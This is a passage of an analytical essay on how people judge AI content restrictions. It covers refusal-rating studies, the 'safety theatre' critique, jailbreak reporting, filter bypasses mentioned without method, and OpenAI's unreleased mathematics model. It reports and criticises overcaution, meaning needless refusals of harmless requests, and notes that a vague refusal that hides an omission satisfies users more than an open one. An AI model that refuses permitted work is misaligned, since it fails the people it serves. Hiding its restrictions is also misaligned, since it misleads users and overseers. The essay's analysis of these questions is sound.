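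Anthropic still labels the scale an early draft, and no developer outside the original group appears to have adopted it. The episode also led to a programme through which anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and as of August it had no equivalent programme for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

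## How public perception shapes judgements of restrictions

People judge content restrictions by the cases they can see, and most of those are failures, such as a chatbot refusing a harmless question or handing over an attack plan. Nobody sees the attack that a restriction prevented, because the person who might have carried it out gave up and told no one. The public also has a limited view of the pace of AI development, because it can try the models that companies release but hears about the others only when a company mentions them.

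### Why a quiet decade proves little

Suppose that a model with no filter would contribute to a serious attack in 4% of years, and that a good filter would cut this to 1%. An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a new filter is good and that it does nothing. After ten years without an attack, the chance that the filter is good has risen only to:

0.99^10 / (0.99^10 + 0.96^10) ≈ 58%

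Ten years without an attack were fairly likely whether or not the filter was good, so they are weak evidence that it works. But if an attack happens in the first year, the chance that the filter is good falls to 20%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even someone who reasons perfectly will come to trust a good filter slowly and may lose that trust after a single attack.

Most people also judge restrictions by their own frustrating experiences with them. If a filter keeps blocking a pharmacist's questions about overdoses, the pharmacist will remember the refusals but won't see any poisonings it prevented, so even a useful filter will seem pointless.

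A useless filter can look responsible, because the more harmless messages it blocks, the more dangerous requests its developer can claim to have stopped. If a chatbot blocks every message containing the word "bomb", its developer might announce that it stopped a million dangerous requests last year. Most would have come from people asking about bath bombs or the Second World War, and anyone planning an attack could have used another word.

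Companies have a lopsided view too, because they can measure the users they annoy. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, does this using conversation logs from 15 models, most of them now old. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. Kireyev compared how often people wrote again after each kind of reply. Thirteen combinations of model and log set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

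This analysis costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. The company cannot tell from its logs what a refused user would have done with the answer, so it has a precise figure for lost customers but none for prevented harm. Kireyev looked only at conversations that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky, so some of the customers the company counts as lost may be people the restriction was meant to stop.

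### How people rate refusals

Experiments confirm that people dislike refusals, even when the chatbot has a good reason. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States. Each participant read a request and the motive behind it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend a particular group. The participant then read a prewritten reply and answered questions on a seven-point scale, including "How satisfied are you with how the chatbot handled your request?"

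People preferred a full answer whether the user's motive was innocent or malicious. Their ratings depended mostly on whether the reply matched their expectations and hardly at all on the motive, even when the researchers asked how appropriate the reply was "from an ethical standpoint". What the chatbot did also predicted what people thought was ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive. People may therefore learn partly from chatbots what chatbots ought to refuse, in which case opinions about restrictions will change as the products change.

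The least unpopular way to withhold information was a vague, general reply that didn't admit to leaving anything out. It lowered people's ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. People were also least likely to notice this kind of refusal, so a company that cared only about satisfaction scores would have a reason to hide its restrictions rather than be open about them. But hiding them is risky. Users were furious when they found out about Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5.

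The participants were role-playing, however, and the requests sounded harmless. One was a question about how vaccines work. People might be more forgiving if they saw a chatbot refuse to help with a nerve agent.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 questions with prewritten replies. Some replies were refusals, and half of the answers were false. After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction with the AI's answer from 1 to 5. They recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but they were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal.

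Explaining a refusal helped only if refusals were rare:

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with a refusal, no reason given | Satisfaction with a refusal, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Nahar and colleagues also found no evidence that refusals made people trust the chatbot's other answers more, as they should if they took a refusal as a sign that it answers only when it is sure. People who never saw a refusal were slightly more satisfied overall (3.38) than people who saw two refusals with reasons (3.21), although the first group received more false answers. The chatbot refused because information was missing or conflicting, not for safety reasons, so the result may not fully apply to a filter for weapons content.

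Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Pasch on how people judge refusals made on ethical grounds. The study covers about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time and ethical refusals won 8%. Pasch did not adjust for other differences between the conversations, so the refusals may not explain the whole gap.

These ratings measure how people feel about a reply or a chatbot, not whether they believe a company's reasons for restricting it. They are also poor evidence of what people want as citizens, since someone can resent being searched at an airport and still want other passengers to be searched.

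### The case for calling it theatre

The argument that restrictions are "safety theatre" took shape when image generators such as DALL·E 2 were new and refused to draw real faces. Critics questioned companies' motives, saying that a company that really believed its model could do serious damage would keep it to itself. They argued that companies were releasing models with filters while publishing enough detail for others to build unfiltered versions within months, so the damage would still happen and someone else would be blamed for it.

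The critics were roughly right about the timing, since open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by three to four months in general ability. But Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed that a few months can be useful. Companies have also done what the critics said a sincere company would do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and its filters for Fable drove away biologists who would have paid for the model. Fear of lawsuits could still explain some of this, because a company whose product helped cause an epidemic might not survive. But a restriction can be useful even if the motive for it is selfish. X tightened Grok's restrictions under pressure from regulators, and the change still protected the women whose photos Grok then refused to alter.

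The critics also argued that a filter creates an illusion of safety. They said that it hides what the model can do, so the public relaxes and serious faults go uncorrected because few people see them. One early reply was that hardly anyone thinks an image generator is safe because it refuses some prompts, and that most people know the filter leaves the underlying problem in place and differ mainly in how much they care about it. Another reply was that safety researchers most fear systems that get around the limits their makers set, and a model that a simple filter can control is not one of these.

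The reply about public opinion has held up fairly well. When officials learned of one bypass of Fable's filters, they were alarmed enough to force the model's suspension, which suggests the filters had not given them a false sense of safety. The worry about uncorrected faults applies less to developers, who can test their models with the filters off, than to outsiders, who usually can't. Independent researchers may therefore miss a fault that a filter hides, and have to trust the company to find it.

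The most serious criticism of needless restrictions is that they discredit work on larger dangers. Someone who first encounters "AI safety" when a model refuses to draw a senator may dismiss a later warning about engineered viruses. Some critics thought this effect was worst among conservatives, who already suspected technology companies of political bias. Others pointed out that people on the left were just as annoyed when filters blocked sex education. Sceptics replied that people worried about offensive output and people worried about catastrophe were quarrelling before these filters existed, and would have continued without them.

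The charge has some later support. Dai and colleagues note that refusals carry moral and ethical judgements, which helps to explain why a needless refusal can look like censorship. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd. Dean Ball made the same kind of complaint about Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research.

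Concern about AI's larger dangers persists among the people who build it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. But the signatories' views are weak evidence of whether the public confuses a weapons filter with a ban on cartoons, because they know the field too well to make that mistake.

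An experiment could provide stronger evidence than these examples. Researchers could show half of a large sample a chatbot refusing a harmless request "for safety reasons" and the other half an ordinary answer, then ask everyone whether they support laws against AI-assisted weapons. Lower support in the first group would be evidence for the critics' view.

The critics advised telling users honestly when a restriction exists for legal reasons, and removing unwanted material from the training data where possible instead of blocking requests. Giving honest reasons seems worthwhile, though the results of Nahar and colleagues suggest that it will soothe people only if refusals are rare. Filtering the training data annoys users less because they never see a refusal, but this also makes the restriction harder for outsiders to notice and criticise.

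### What OpenAI's mathematics revealed

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a new model for internal use. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most famous in mathematics. On September 22, OpenAI introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the public.

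On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by the internal model. They fall into 372 families of results, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two.

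Anyone who judged AI that week by the models they could use would have badly underestimated it. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the summer, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. In both cases, people learned of the gap between public and internal models only because OpenAI chose to publish. A company that wanted to hide a similar advance in a field such as chip design could have said nothing.

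The mathematical results do not show that content restrictions caused the gap. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is "working to responsibly release" the model, a phrase that could refer to filters, safety tests or the ordinary work of preparing a product.

The gap explains why people can mistake a pause in releases for a pause in development. Imagine a company that finishes a better model every two months but stops releasing them for six. The public sees no progress for half a year, then three models' worth at once. Commentators might say first that AI had stalled and then that it had sped up sharply, although the research had moved at the same speed throughout. People could also make the opposite mistake, because a company that had stopped all training could keep releasing models from its stockpile for months and appear to be developing them as fast as ever.

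Anthropic's November 2026 announcement was easy to misread because it combined a pause in general releases with a short delay to one training run. A reader who saw only a headline about a pause could easily have credited or blamed the filters for slowing research.

### Whether the public needs to see the models

Some people conclude that companies should release their best models sooner, so that everyone knows what is coming. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about its results, warns that research on private models could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. OpenAI replies that it needs such tests to build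 better tools for science.

Politicians may need even more notice than mathematicians. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If lawmakers are that slow, they lose time every month that they know only about older models. A legislator who has watched a chatbot do an aide's job in ten minutes may also be easier to persuade than one who has read a report about it.

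Others fear that releases mainly speed up the AI race, because every strong new product gives rivals something to match, as ChatGPT did. Mowshowitz similarly worries that Anthropic's example draws others into the race.

The record gives some support to both sides. The US government acted against Fable three days after its release, but because of a private warning from Amazon rather than complaints from public users. Officials were already worried about Mythos, which the public had never been able to use. *Pacing the Frontier* also came from employees who did not need a release to alarm them, since many of them work at the companies that build these models. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That is, it lets each person who is worried see that the others are too.

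Companies can inform people about a model without releasing it, and keeping a model private can still cause the competitive harm. The 722 manuscripts showed every rival that such results were possible and roughly how much computing each had taken. AGMAI urges companies not to use mathematical results to market their models. A company that advertises a model without releasing it can spur its competitors while leaving the public unable to check what the model does. Detailed information about private models would give lawmakers most of what they need with less risk of misuse than a release would, though it would probably make less of an impression on everyone else.

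A leading developer could also inform the public by halting its work and saying why. Häggström supports this proposal, called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). A halt might be more convincing than any essay, because the company would give up a great deal of money. But it would work only if outsiders could tell that the company had stopped development and not just releases.

### Evidence that is harder to misread

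The mathematicians have written rules against selective evidence that developers could adapt to content restrictions. For each result, AGMAI wants a company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants a company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

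When OpenAI published its ten results in the summer, the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success. In October, OpenAI reported that the number was about 4,000. If each family of results settles one of those problems, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That rate is still extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, but a list of successes alone gives a considerably different impression.

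Reports of jailbreaks need the same treatment. A tester who announces a bypass should say how many attempts and hours it took, and a company that announces a strong filter should say how many skilled people tried to break it and for how long. Both should promise to publish the result before they know what it is, because otherwise companies will tend to publish their successes and critics the failures.

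Needless refusals are easier to count than prevented attacks. An outside group could take a random sample of 1,000 refusals, with users' names removed, and have experts judge what share of the requests were harmless. The estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, making it far better evidence than screenshots of individual refusals. The group could also publish separate figures for biologists or security workers if it sampled enough of their requests.

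Such a group would have to be independent, and the mathematicians offer a model for this too. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the nine members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides their technical support. OpenAI's response to public criticism from mathematicians led to the group's creation, so a company can help start an independent body without controlling it.

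OpenAI followed only part of AGMAI's advice. It published the number of problems attempted, an estimate of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. But AGMAI had asked for an archive that no AI company controls, and OpenAI put the papers in its own GitHub repository, though it said it was still exploring community-run alternatives. Outside control matters even more for tests of filters, because a company has a stronger reason to hide an embarrassing bypass than a faulty proof.

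Judging a pause requires a different kind of evidence. A company that announces one could state separately whether it has stopped releasing models, using new ones in its own research, or training them. Outsiders can check only whether it has stopped releasing them. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei wants the law to require evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. They could tell outsiders whether training had stopped, provided the company could not prevent them from doing so.
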